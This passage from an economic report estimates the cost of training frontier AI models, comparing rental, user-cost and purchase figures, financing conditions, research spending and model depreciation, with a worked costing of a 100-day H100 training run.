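Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose of the threshold. Supporters of SB 1047 presented the $100 million figure as a way to keep startups and universities from coming under the law just because computing had become cheap. A threshold that allows more computing as prices fall does limit the burden on small developers. But it fails to track everyone who can build a model with dangerous capabilities, because it exempts larger runs as more developers become able to afford them.

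The alternatives, revenue and FLOP counts, also have gaps. Revenue is easy to audit and doesn't depend on the chip market, but a new company with billions from investors and no product has hardly any. Under SB 53, such a company would still have to meet the lighter duties that apply to every frontier developer, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. A FLOP count also stays fixed when rents change, but it doesn't measure how well a developer uses the computation. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, so they fall below the California and New York thresholds, though probably above the European one.

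A legislature could keep the dollar threshold from moving by writing a price into the law, say $2 per H100-hour. A threshold of $100 million would then just mean 50 million H100-hours, which is a fixed number of FLOP at a given utilization.

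## What does it cost to buy the whole cluster?

A developer that can't rent a cluster has to buy one before it can train anything. By Cottier and colleagues' method, the 25,000 A100s in the GPT-4 example cost $375 million on their own and about $765 million with their servers and network. Neither figure includes the building or power equipment.

From 40 such estimates, the researchers found that acquisition costs grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.1 to 3.0. Their other results imply that these costs only roughly doubled each year, because amortized costs grew 2.4-fold annually while runs became 1.2 times as long. The researchers attribute the difference to the two analyses covering different models.

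If the cost of a cluster grew 2.5-fold a year from GPT-4's $800 million in March 2023, it would reach about $20 billion by September 2026. With twofold growth, it would reach $9 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs. If those were Blackwell chips, 100,000 of them would cost about $4.2 billion at $3 million for a rack of 72, the price the Bank of Italy economists used. Even the slower trend would then overestimate the cluster's cost, unless OpenAI used more than twice that many chips.

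### Buildings and power

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center full of Nvidia's 72-chip racks costs $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run. It assumes that the computing equipment draws 71 percent of its capacity on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to the power bill. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity comes to about $590 million a year, or two thirds of the running costs.

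To compare the purchase price with the running costs, Epoch AI converts it into a yearly charge of 24 cents for each dollar spent on servers and network and 13 cents for each dollar spent on the facility. The charges cover both the loss of value and a return on the money invested, making them a version of the user cost. Adding running costs brings the total to $8.5 billion a year. These figures imply that roughly $24 billion of the $38 billion is for servers and network and roughly $14 billion is for everything else. At $3 million a rack, $24 billion buys more than half a million chips.

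Much of the remaining $14 billion pays for equipment that supplies power and removes heat. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* summarizes a breakdown by Bernstein, an investment research firm, in which mechanical and electrical systems make up close to a third of all spending. Generators and turbines account for about 6 percent, transformers for 5, and backup power and cooling for 4 each.

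Other estimates range from $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, partly because people measure the gigawatt differently. Epoch AI earlier estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, since some of a facility's power never reaches the servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost as high as $50 billion, according to The Information.

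By Epoch AI's figures, the facility adds almost 60 percent to the price of the hardware. A group that bought GPT-4's $765 million cluster but had no data center for it would need about $1.2 billion in total. It could lease space instead, but data center leases are long. CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns* reports that some smaller cloud companies sign for 15 years, while their customers commit for anything from a few hours to a few years.

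### How the purchase price compares with the amortized cost

The 10-to-100-fold gap that Cottier and colleagues found between acquisition and amortized costs follows from three numbers: the yearly loss of value d, the cluster's age in years when training starts, a, and the length of the run in years, T. Leaving out electricity:

value lost in the run = purchase price × (1 − d)^a × [1 − (1 − d)^T]

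A new cluster that loses 28 percent of its value a year loses 8.6 percent in a 100-day run, so its purchase price is 12 times the loss. If the cluster is already 1.75 years old, the same run uses up less than 5 percent of the original price, and the ratio of price to loss is 21. Spreading the price evenly over five years assigns 5.5 percent of it to the run, a ratio of 18. The table gives the ratio for other cases.

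| Yearly loss of value | New cluster, 30 days | New cluster, 100 days | New cluster, 180 days | 1.75 years old, 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75 | 23 | 13 | 31 |
| 28% | 38 | 12 | 7 | 21 |
| 45% | 21 | 7 | 4 | 19 |

The ratio falls as the run gets longer, so a developer can spend less upfront by training on a smaller cluster for longer. GPT-4's 58 million chip-hours, spread over a full year, would need only about 6,600 chips, and a cluster of that size costs around $200 million instead of $765 million. A company racing its competitors would be unlikely to accept the delay, but a group that wanted one dangerous capability might not mind it. The least such a group would have to spend is therefore lower than the price of a leading company's cluster.

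### The argument for counting the full price

The AI researcher Yafah Edelman defines the cost of a frontier model as the money a company has to spend to create it. This includes the full price of the hardware, plus about a year of salaries, electricity and other running costs. Edelman estimates that renting the hardware for GPT-4's final run would have cost only about $60 million. But cloud companies offer such low rates to customers who commit for years, and the payments continue long after the model is finished. Edelman thinks such a commitment is closer to a mortgage than a rental.

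On this basis Edelman put GPT-4 at about half a billion dollars. Part of the evidence was a leaked projection that OpenAI would spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, and $89 million on staff. Those sums covered everything the company did that year, so they only loosely indicate the cost of one model. A rough estimate of the hardware's price also came to $500 million. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $800 million is higher mainly because they assume that chips make up just under half of a cluster's price, while Edelman assumes 70 percent. If 25,000 chips at $15,000 each are 70 percent of the price, the whole cluster costs $536 million.

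The developer can reuse the chips, rent them out or sell them after the run, so the run costs only the value the developer expects them to lose. For a new $765 million cluster, that is about $65 million over 97 days, leaving hardware worth about $700 million.

Both sides can accept these numbers, but they disagree about how likely the owner is to recover the $700 million. A 10 percent chance of recovering nothing adds $70 million to the expected cost of the run, more than doubling it. If the owner is certain to find a buyer, but only at 30 percent below the market price, the cost rises by $210 million. Edelman is also right that somebody has to put up the whole $765 million before the run starts, however much the owner recovers later.

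### When can an owner recover the rest?

For an established developer, the reply to Edelman is mostly correct. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company whose computing needs grow that fast can use its chips for other work as soon as a training run ends.

The case for buying is much weaker for a group that only wants to train one model. The market for used chips is thin, and a working cluster is harder to value than an uninstalled chip. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, discusses a $5 billion debt deal from June 2025. If xAI defaults, the deal allows its lenders to take over its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster and rent it out until they are repaid. McNulty doubts that they would want to, because a cluster's value depends on how well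 it is running and on whether the engineers who understand it have stayed. A developer that tried to sell its cluster after a single run would face the same problem.

Secrecy makes selling the chips even riskier, but the owner can still reuse them. Sanctions mostly affect how much money a buyer needs upfront. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for certain advanced chips. Banks have since examined Asian borrowers more closely and delayed plans to share loans among several lenders, in case some borrowers don't get licenses, according to AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). Citi and JPMorgan had already written chip-export terms into a loan to Bridge Data Centres, according to Dina's *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. A buyer under sanctions would probably have to pay cash, but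 it might not lose more when reselling the chips, since other buyers without legal access could pay well for them.

Edelman's point about commitments is strongest for take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer pays for all the agreed capacity, used or not. A developer that signs a five-year contract but needs only 100 days owes about 18 times the rent for its run. It may be able to sublet the remaining time, but only at the going rent. On a short contract, it owes little more than the rent for the run. Even the leading companies risk buying too much capacity, which cuts into their margins, or too little, which sends customers to competitors. They often have to buy it before they know how much customers will want, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out.

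### Borrowing against chips

Lenders can supply part of the purchase price. *GPU Financing for Data Centers*, a marketing page from a GPU financing company, gives typical terms as a down payment of 20 to 50 percent, with the rest repaid over one to three years. On a $765 million cluster, the down payment would be between $153 million and $383 million. With the smallest down payment and a three-year loan at 10 percent interest, the buyer would also owe about $20 million a month. By the end of a 97-day run, it would have paid around $215 million, including the down payment.

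A one-time buyer would be unlikely to get those terms on a loan that large. Chip lenders worry about what the chips will be worth when the debt comes due. CoreWeave reassured its lenders by agreeing to pay down the principal early, according to the financial news service 9fin. Lenders also rely heavily on the income the chips will earn. According to SemiAnalysis, a new cloud company needs both a committed customer and a lender before a data center operator will take it on. A group that trains a model for its own use has no such customer.

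Companies with the right contracts have been able to borrow cheaply. The Energy Mag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi* (2026) gives the terms of an $8.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, secured mainly by its GPUs. The company can draw the money until June 2027 and must repay it by March 2032. Interest on the floating-rate part is 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans in dollars, and interest on the fixed-rate part is just under 6 percent.

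Nvidia has tried to make chips acceptable as collateral in their own right, much as airliners are. In August 2026 it announced a $500 billion plan for chip-backed loans with Blackstone, Apollo, KKR and other investors, and said it might guarantee up to 25 percent of the chips' residual value in some deals. Lenders wanted more, and some doubted Nvidia's claim that its most specialized chips can earn revenue for ten years, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Nvidia's guarantees also don't replace lenders. Its $105 billion guarantee for an OpenAI campus in Ohio applies only once financing, land, power and computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

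### How Anthropic financed its clusters

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic got huge clusters without paying for them up front. In November 2025 the company announced it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, although its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors then committed nearly $50 billion in debt for the project.

About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the debt. The investors release the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never far exceeds the collateral. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, covers part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest portion with Broadcom's support carries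 5.75 percent interest. The $4.5 billion without it carries 8.5 percent, partly because those investors are also repaid last.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centers, with Google backing the rent. One of them, Lake Mariner, has an initial lease of ten years, and its debt carries 7.75 percent interest even with Google's support.

If the TPU debt has an average interest rate of about 6 percent and Anthropic repays it in equal payments over five years, the company would owe roughly $8.2 billion a year, or $41 billion in total. One year's payments would have used nearly all of its annualized revenue at the end of 2025. Its revenue then grew more than fivefold by May 2026, which made the commitment look far safer than it had when much of the financing was arranged.

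Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The evidence supports this for a company with fast-growing sales and suppliers that want it to expand. The evidence is much weaker for other companies, since investors took only 13 percent of the TPU debt without Broadcom's support. The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in an article about a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These smaller cloud companies have to borrow most of their money.

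### Tighter lending in late 2026

Epoch AI published its study in August, before lenders became more cautious. Doubts about chips as collateral were public by early October, and in the middle of that month *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reported that Wall Street seemed to be reaching its limit. The November reports of tighter lending come from Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026), published on November 9. Some banks that had been competing for AI deals a few weeks earlier were now reluctant to finance more, even with guarantees from companies such as Google.

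That claim rests on anonymous sources who named no banks, and two of them said the change had happened within the past few days, just after a sharp fall in technology stocks. The report's market data are more reliable and show a milder change. The extra interest that investors demand on ten-year bonds from the largest cloud companies had risen by about half a percentage point during the year, compared with a fifth of a point for strong industrial companies. In October, Nebius dropped plans for a high-yield bond but got a $3.5 billion loan from Citigroup. Goldman Sachs expected the largest cloud companies to issue $420 billion of debt in 2027, up from $250 billion in fiscal 2026.

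By early December, investors were separating companies with established earnings from those that depend on future revenue, and the price of data center companies' debt had fallen most, according to The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026). A group with no revenue would be in the second category. An extra half a percentage point of interest on a $765 million cluster adds less than $4 million a year, but a buyer that no bank will lend to has to find the whole amount itself.

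## What does it cost to develop a model and stay at the frontier?

The prices so far cover only the final training run. Before that run, a developer trains many smaller models to learn which methods work, generates artificial training data, and abandons attempts that fail. It also trains some models that it never releases. The cost of developing a model includes all this work, which uses the same expensive chips as the final run and needs well-paid researchers.

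### The final run's share of research computing

Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | About $500 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | About $32 million | 22.6% |
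| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | About $27 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on computing. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

The Chinese companies didn't publish what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated it. They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because a developer pays for computing months before a release. They then converted each model's FLOP into chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, and multiplied by an hourly rental price. They didn't know the utilization or the rental price, so they drew both at random 50,000 times, mostly from ranges of 15 to 35 percent for utilization and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the price.

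Within those ranges, a run at 15 percent utilization and $3.00 an hour costs 4.7 times as much as the same run at 35 percent and $1.50. Reinforcement learning is even harder to price because it consists largely of running the model, which keeps chips less busy than pre-training does. Denain and Wu put its utilization at 5 to 20 percent in their main text but at 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. The lower range makes the same work two to five times as expensive.

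MiniMax's share is the least certain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02's final run cost $18 million, but it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent, but this is somewhat too low because the research spending still includes the work on video. The reporting period is also in doubt. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's spending at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, which would make a full year's research spending higher and the final runs' share lower. Z.ai's share is probably a little too high, because its disclosed spending covers mainly fees to outside cloud companies and leaves out the equipment it owns.

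As a rough check, the leaked projection that Edelman used had OpenAI spending $416 million on computing and data in 2022. A final GPT-4 run costing $40 million to $60 million would be 10 to 14 percent of that, although the projection also covered work unrelated to GPT-4.

The final run's share of the computation is probably higher than its share of the spending, because chips are idle more often during experiments. The tenfold ratio is an average for a company that keeps doing research, so multiplying a run's cost by ten does not reliably give the development cost of that model. Some of a year's experiments produce methods that the company will use in later models, and some lead nowhere. The ratio probably overstates what a group would need to build one model with known methods.

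### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known low figure for the cost of an AI model covers only the final training run. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, and its technical report put the training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, or about 54 days. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments with the model's design, methods and data.

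The figure is reasonable as a rental cost. Rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour would put it between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. Readers were confused because they compared it with the billions that American companies spend in a year, which pay for whole research programs and for serving customers. If final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's research computing as at the other three companies, the computing behind V3 would have cost $25 million to $58 million. DeepSeek has not published its share.

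The rental figure is also a poor guide to the upfront cost of training without a cloud provider. At the March 2026 resale price of an H100, 2,048 chips with their servers and network would cost roughly $90 million to $115 million.

### Staff

Cottier and colleagues estimated the development costs of four older models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total. For GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, that pay came to tens of millions of dollars on top of the cost of computing.

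Newer evidence covers whole companies. The table shows Epoch AI's breakdown of their expenses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Computing to serve customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), with other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
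| Other | Included in staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |

Staff accounted for 25 percent of combined spending on staff and research computing at MiniMax and 28 percent at Z.ai. Both shares are just below the range for the older models, and they include employees who sell or run products, so the share for researchers alone is lower. Anthropic's share was at most 41 percent.

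The Anthropic column is the least reliable because it relies on press reports of the company's projections, which implied a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing later showed an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). The two measures of loss differ, but if revenue was close to the projection, total expenses were probably above $12 billion.

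### What the leading companies spend now

Spending in 2026 is much higher than these 2025 totals. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

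Much of this money pays for serving customers, and developers seldom publish the split. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) puts the share that served Anthropic's customers in the first half of 2026 at less than a third. That leaves about $6 billion, most of it for research. At October's H100 rents, $6 billion would pay for about 25 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, and most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than that. The exact share spent on final runs is unclear because the company released several models in 2026 and the largest may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. But even five runs of 10^26 FLOP would account for less than a fifth of the money.

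Growing this fast is itself expensive. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion in charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year deals (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term contracts made up about half of the quarter's computing bill. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

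Customers pay for most of what Anthropic spends. In the third quarter, its revenue was $17.0 billion and its operating expenses were $17.5 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), so it has used only about $10 billion of investors' money, even though it spends tens of billions of dollars a year. A developer without customers would have to raise everything it spent.

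### Is a model an expense or an asset?

Companies spread the price of their chips over several years, but US accounting rules require them to count most research done on those chips as an expense right away, since nobody can be sure that it will pay off. International rules let a company record some late-stage development as an asset, but only under strict conditions. A model that earns billions of dollars can therefore be missing from its developer's balance sheet while the chips that trained it are listed on it.

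The System of National Accounts, the international standard for national accounting, has treated research and development as investment in an asset since its 2008 edition. Developers usually sell access to a model and keep the model itself, so it has no market price, and statisticians value it at the sum of its costs: wages, purchases such as electricity and rented chips, and the use of the company's own equipment, including a return on the money invested in it. By convention the sum includes research that failed. On this basis, OpenAI's investment in models in 2024 was all $5 billion of its research computing plus salaries, at least ten times the cost of the final training runs.

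Under this rule, a model's value includes the rent on the chips if the developer rents them, or their user cost if it owns them. It excludes the full price of the cluster, which is a separate asset, because including it would count the same chips twice.

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts extends this treatment to data, so a company's training data can also count as an asset. It also has statisticians show AI separately within computer software. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, propose treating training as investment in "model capital", which statistical agencies could then list as its own category of intellectual property.

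Korinek and McKelvey estimated this investment in the United States from the electricity that AI data centers use. They converted the electricity into chip-hours, priced those at the lowest contract rents they could find, and assumed that half of all AI computing goes to research and training. Their estimates are $18 billion for 2023, $45 billion for 2024 and $110 billion for 2025.

Korinek and McKelvey say they assumed that half of computing goes to research because the data are poor, and Anthropic's figures suggest that this share may be too low for the leading developers. If two thirds went to research, the 2025 figure would be $146 billion. Salaries and data would add to that, since the estimate includes only computing. The estimate also doesn't account for how much more each dollar buys as chips and algorithms improve. After adjusting for those improvements, they find that training output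 grew almost ninefold in each of the last two years.

### How fast a model loses its customers

Until recently, nobody had measured how fast AI models depreciate. Zhang and colleagues did so with sales records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can buy access to models from nearly every developer through one connection and switch between them by changing a line of code. They rebuilt the weekly sales of each model version from pages saved by the Internet Archive and from OpenRouter's own data service. They then added prices and test scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models. The data cover 358 versions from 41 developers over 138 weeks, from February 2024 to October 2026.

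For each version, they multiplied the tokens it processed in a week by its list price and divided the result by all paid revenue on the marketplace that week. They started counting four weeks after a version appeared, to give customers time to adopt it. They classed a version as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth of those on sale when it appeared.

The typical frontier model version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20, and 96 percent within a year. The rate varied widely by use. The share halved about every nine weeks in programming and took seven months to halve in role-play, but it did not fall in translation.

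To find out where the customers went, Zhang and colleagues assumed that versions at least 26 weeks old whose price had not changed kept the same appeal, and measured everything else against them. They estimated that newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers switch between one company's products. Price cuts accounted for almost none of the loss. The result holds for age thresholds from 12 to 45 weeks, but with a threshold of a year the rivals' part drops to 53 percent.

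The 96 percent is a fall in market share. Because the market was growing about twelvefold a year, versions still on sale after a year earned only about 8 percent less in dollars than they had after their first month. But OpenRouter's revenue has grown faster than that of the big developers. If the market had grown only as fast as their revenue, the fall in dollars would have been 67 to 78 percent. National accountants would count the fall in share as depreciation and record market growth separately, as a change in price. The developer's wealth depends on the dollar figure, as the chip owner's did.

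OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. Large companies that have tested a model thoroughly and built it into their systems probably switch more slowly. Users of a developer's own app may move faster, since the app usually switches them to the new model on the day of release.

The table shows how much of a model that cost $1 billion would remain on the books after one year under different rates.

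| Treatment | Yearly loss | Left after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts, research expensed | All at once | $0 |
| A frontier version, measured by revenue share | 96% | $40 million |
| US official rate for software a company writes for itself | 33% | $670 million |
| US official rates for research in similar industries | 16–22% | $780–840 million |

For a single version, the crude rule in company accounts is much closer to the measured rate than the official rates are. But a developer also gains knowledge, data and a pre-trained base that it can use for its next models. Zhang and colleagues measured how long this advantage lasts by looking at how quickly rivals caught up after a release put a company ahead. The lead shrank by 39 to 50 percent a year, far more slowly than a version lost its share. No developer discloses how much of its development spending goes to lasting knowledge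 and how much to a version that will soon be obsolete.

Companies keep serving old model versions long after most customers have left. The median developer announces a version's retirement 11 months after release and shuts it down after 16 months. By the announcement, the version has fallen to 2.5 percent of its peak share and earned 88 percent of the revenue it will ever bring in on the marketplace.

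A developer therefore has little time to earn back its money. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a gross margin of 60 percent, a version must reach annual revenue of about three times its development cost within about a month of launch. For a $1 billion model, that is $3 billion a year. Few versions can do this alone, but a company can build several from one pre-trained base and spread the cost over them.

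### Paying once and paying every year

According to Zhang and colleagues, a leading developer that stopped releasing models while its rivals kept improving would lose about 87 percent of its market share in a year. Even if every company selling closed models stopped at once, each would lose about 41 percent of its share a year to models that anyone can download. Over its life, a flagship model faces more than one new rival of similar or greater ability every two weeks. Staying at the frontier is therefore a recurring cost, which now runs to tens of billions of dollars a year for Anthropic and OpenAI.

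The old model's parameters don't change, so it answers questions as well as it did on the day of release. It loses revenue because customers can get something better, but that doesn't matter to a group that wants the model for its own use. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2030. The group pays for development once, and after that it needs only enough chips and electricity to run the model.

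That single payment still exceeds the cost of the final run. Renting H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $228 million in October 2026. If final runs make up 10 to 23 percent of research computing, a group that had to discover its own methods would have to spend $1.0 billion to $2.4 billion on computing, plus salaries. Anthropic spent that much on computing every 9 to 22 days in the third quarter.

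A group that follows others can skip many of the experiments. If that saves a lot of money, companies behind the frontier should use a larger share of their research computing for final training runs. MiniMax's share fits this pattern but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

How long a one-time purchase stays dangerous depends on the capability. A model that writes software exploits loses value to an attacker as defenders use newer models to find and fix the same flaws, though slowly where users are late to install updates. An attacker who wants to keep up may have to pay for a better model. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays useful even after better models come out. Vaccines and detection can reduce the danger, but they take far longer to build than a software patch, so a group seeking that capability has much less reason to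 pay a second time.

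## What does the same run cost under each method?

The runs priced so far differ in size, chips and dates, which makes the methods hard to compare. Suppose a developer trains one model on 100,000 new H100s for 100 days. Each chip runs for 2,400 hours, for a total of 240 million chip-hours. At 30 percent utilization of the H100's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the run uses about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

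Each chip costs $40,000 with its share of the server and network, so the cluster costs $4 billion. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives a similar figure of more than $4 billion for the servers in a cluster of this size. The hardware loses 28 percent of its value a year, and its owner could earn 10 percent a year on the same money elsewhere. The example is close to a real case, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours.

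### The arithmetic

After 100 days the $4 billion cluster keeps 0.72^(100/365), or 91.4 percent, of its value, so it has lost $344 million. A proportional share (100/365) of the first year's $1.12 billion loss would be only $307 million. The run costs more because chips lose value fastest when they are new. In the last 100 days of the same year, the loss would be $271 million.

Over 100 days, a 10 percent yearly return comes to 2.6 percent, or $106 million on $4 billion. Adding that $106 million to the lost value gives a user cost of $450 million in end-of-run dollars.

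Patel and Nishball estimate that such a cluster needs about 150 megawatts for its computing equipment and would use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, with electricity at 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At full power, it would use 436 gigawatt-hours in 100 days. Chips in training draw about three quarters of full power, so the run uses about 327 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $25 million. This brings the owner's cost to about $475 million.

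A developer that rents pays the market price for 240 million chip-hours. At October prices from EconoTimes, the run would cost $658 million at the $2.74 an hour for completed rentals, or $847 million at the advertised rate of $3.53. By November 28 the H100 price was $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes, and the run would cost $708 million.

A renter that can't get a 100-day contract may have to sign for a year. At SemiAnalysis's one-year price of $2.35 per chip-hour in March 2026, it would pay $2.1 billion for 876 million chip-hours, most of them after the run had ended.

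A buyer needs $4 billion for the computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that everything else (buildings, power equipment and cooling) costs $14 billion per gigawatt of server power, so 150 megawatts adds about $2.1 billion.

| Costing | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of value | 8.6% of $4 billion | $344 million | How much less is the hardware worth after the run? |
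| User cost | Loss of value + $106 million return | $450 million | What does it cost to tie up the hardware? |
| User cost with electricity | $450 million + $25 million | $475 million | What does society give up? |
| Rent, completed rentals | 240 million × $2.74 | $658 million | What does an outsider pay? |
| Rent, advertised rates | 240 million × $3.53 | $847 million | What does an outsider pay without a discount? |
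| One-year rental contract | 876 million × $2.35 | $2.1 billion | What does an outsider owe if short contracts aren't available? |
| Purchase | 100,000 × $40,000 | $4.0 billion | What must an actor raise if nobody will rent to it? |
| Purchase with buildings | $4.0 billion + $2.1 billion | $6.1 billion | What must it raise if it also has no data center? |

### Which figure to use

User cost plus electricity comes closest to what society gives up for the run. It includes the chips' loss of value, the return that the money invested in them could have earned elsewhere, and the electricity used. Rent is higher partly because it includes the cloud company's profit, which passes between companies without using up any resources. A developer without its own chips still has to pay that profit, so rent is the right measure of what the run costs that developer.

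Most of the $4 billion purchase price isn't a cost of the run, because the cluster is still worth about $3.66 billion when the run ends. But an actor without access to a rental market must raise the full price before it can start. The $475 million figure therefore understates what a sanctioned government would need to raise by a factor of more than eight, while the $4 billion figure overstates the cost by the same factor for a developer that will use the chips again for its next model.

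SemiAnalysis lists access to computing for renters other than the largest cloud companies and AI labs among the rental market's most pressing problems. Even a small company with good credit may therefore have to pay something closer to the one-year bill, or the purchase price, than to $658 million.

During a shortage, the user cost can understate what society gives up, but the gap was modest for H100s in October. A rent of $2.74 an hour, less 50 cents for running costs, equals the owner's user cost if the cluster loses 34 percent of its value in a year instead of 28 percent. An owner whose chips stood idle a fifth of the time would have lost a little money at that rent.

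### Why other estimates of the owner's cost are lower

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) gives the owner's cost of an H100-hour as $1.42, excluding any rental margin, which would make the run $341 million. SemiAnalysis calculated elsewhere that even a fairly poor operator borrowing at 13 percent could run an H100 for $1.525 an hour, or $366 million for the run. An earlier cost model for H100 data centers, which Epoch AI has since updated, gave $10.8 million a year per megawatt. For 150 megawatts over 100 days, that is $444 million, including the building.

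Part of the difference comes from the price of the hardware. Patel and Nishball put the full cost of an eight-chip H100 server at $250,000 for a large cloud company in August 2025, or about $31,000 a chip. The rest probably comes from how these models spread the cost over time. Epoch AI's current model charges 24 cents a year for each dollar of servers and network, which would be $263 million for this run, compared with the $450 million above. A level charge amounts to assuming that a chip earns as much in its last year as in its first. It works as an average over a cluster's life, but it is too low for a run on new chips whose rents will fall.

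Epoch AI's depreciation and rental estimates of Grok 4's training cost matched, but the rental estimate assumed a price of about $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour. At October's price of $2.74, the same chip-hours would rent for $674 million.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for a run of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The run lasts 100 days in every row except the last, so lower utilization means more chips.

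| Assumption | Range | User cost with electricity | Rent | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | | $475 million | $658 million | $4.0 billion |
| Utilization (base 30%) | 41% to 15% | $348–951 million | $481 million–$1.3 billion | $2.9–8.0 billion |
| Yearly loss of value (28%) | 15% to 45% | $306–736 million | No change | No change |
| Chip price with server and network ($40,000) | $31,250 to $55,500 | $377–650 million | No change | $3.1–5.6 billion |
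| Rent per chip-hour ($2.74) | $1.70 to $3.53 | No change | $408–847 million | No change |
| Return on capital (10%) | 5% to 20% | $424–575 million | No change | No change |
| Electricity price (7.8 cents) | 7.8 to 20 cents | $475–515 million | No change | No change |
| Length of run (100 days) | 200 to 50 days | $462–483 million | No change | $2.0–8.0 billion |

Utilization has the largest effect on the user cost, changing it 2.7-fold over its range. The loss of value changes it 2.4-fold, the price of the chip 1.7-fold and the return on capital 1.4-fold. The electricity price and the length of the run hardly matter. Utilization also has the largest effect on rent, followed by the hourly price, which changes it 2.1-fold. The purchase price depends most on the length of the run, which changes it fourfold.

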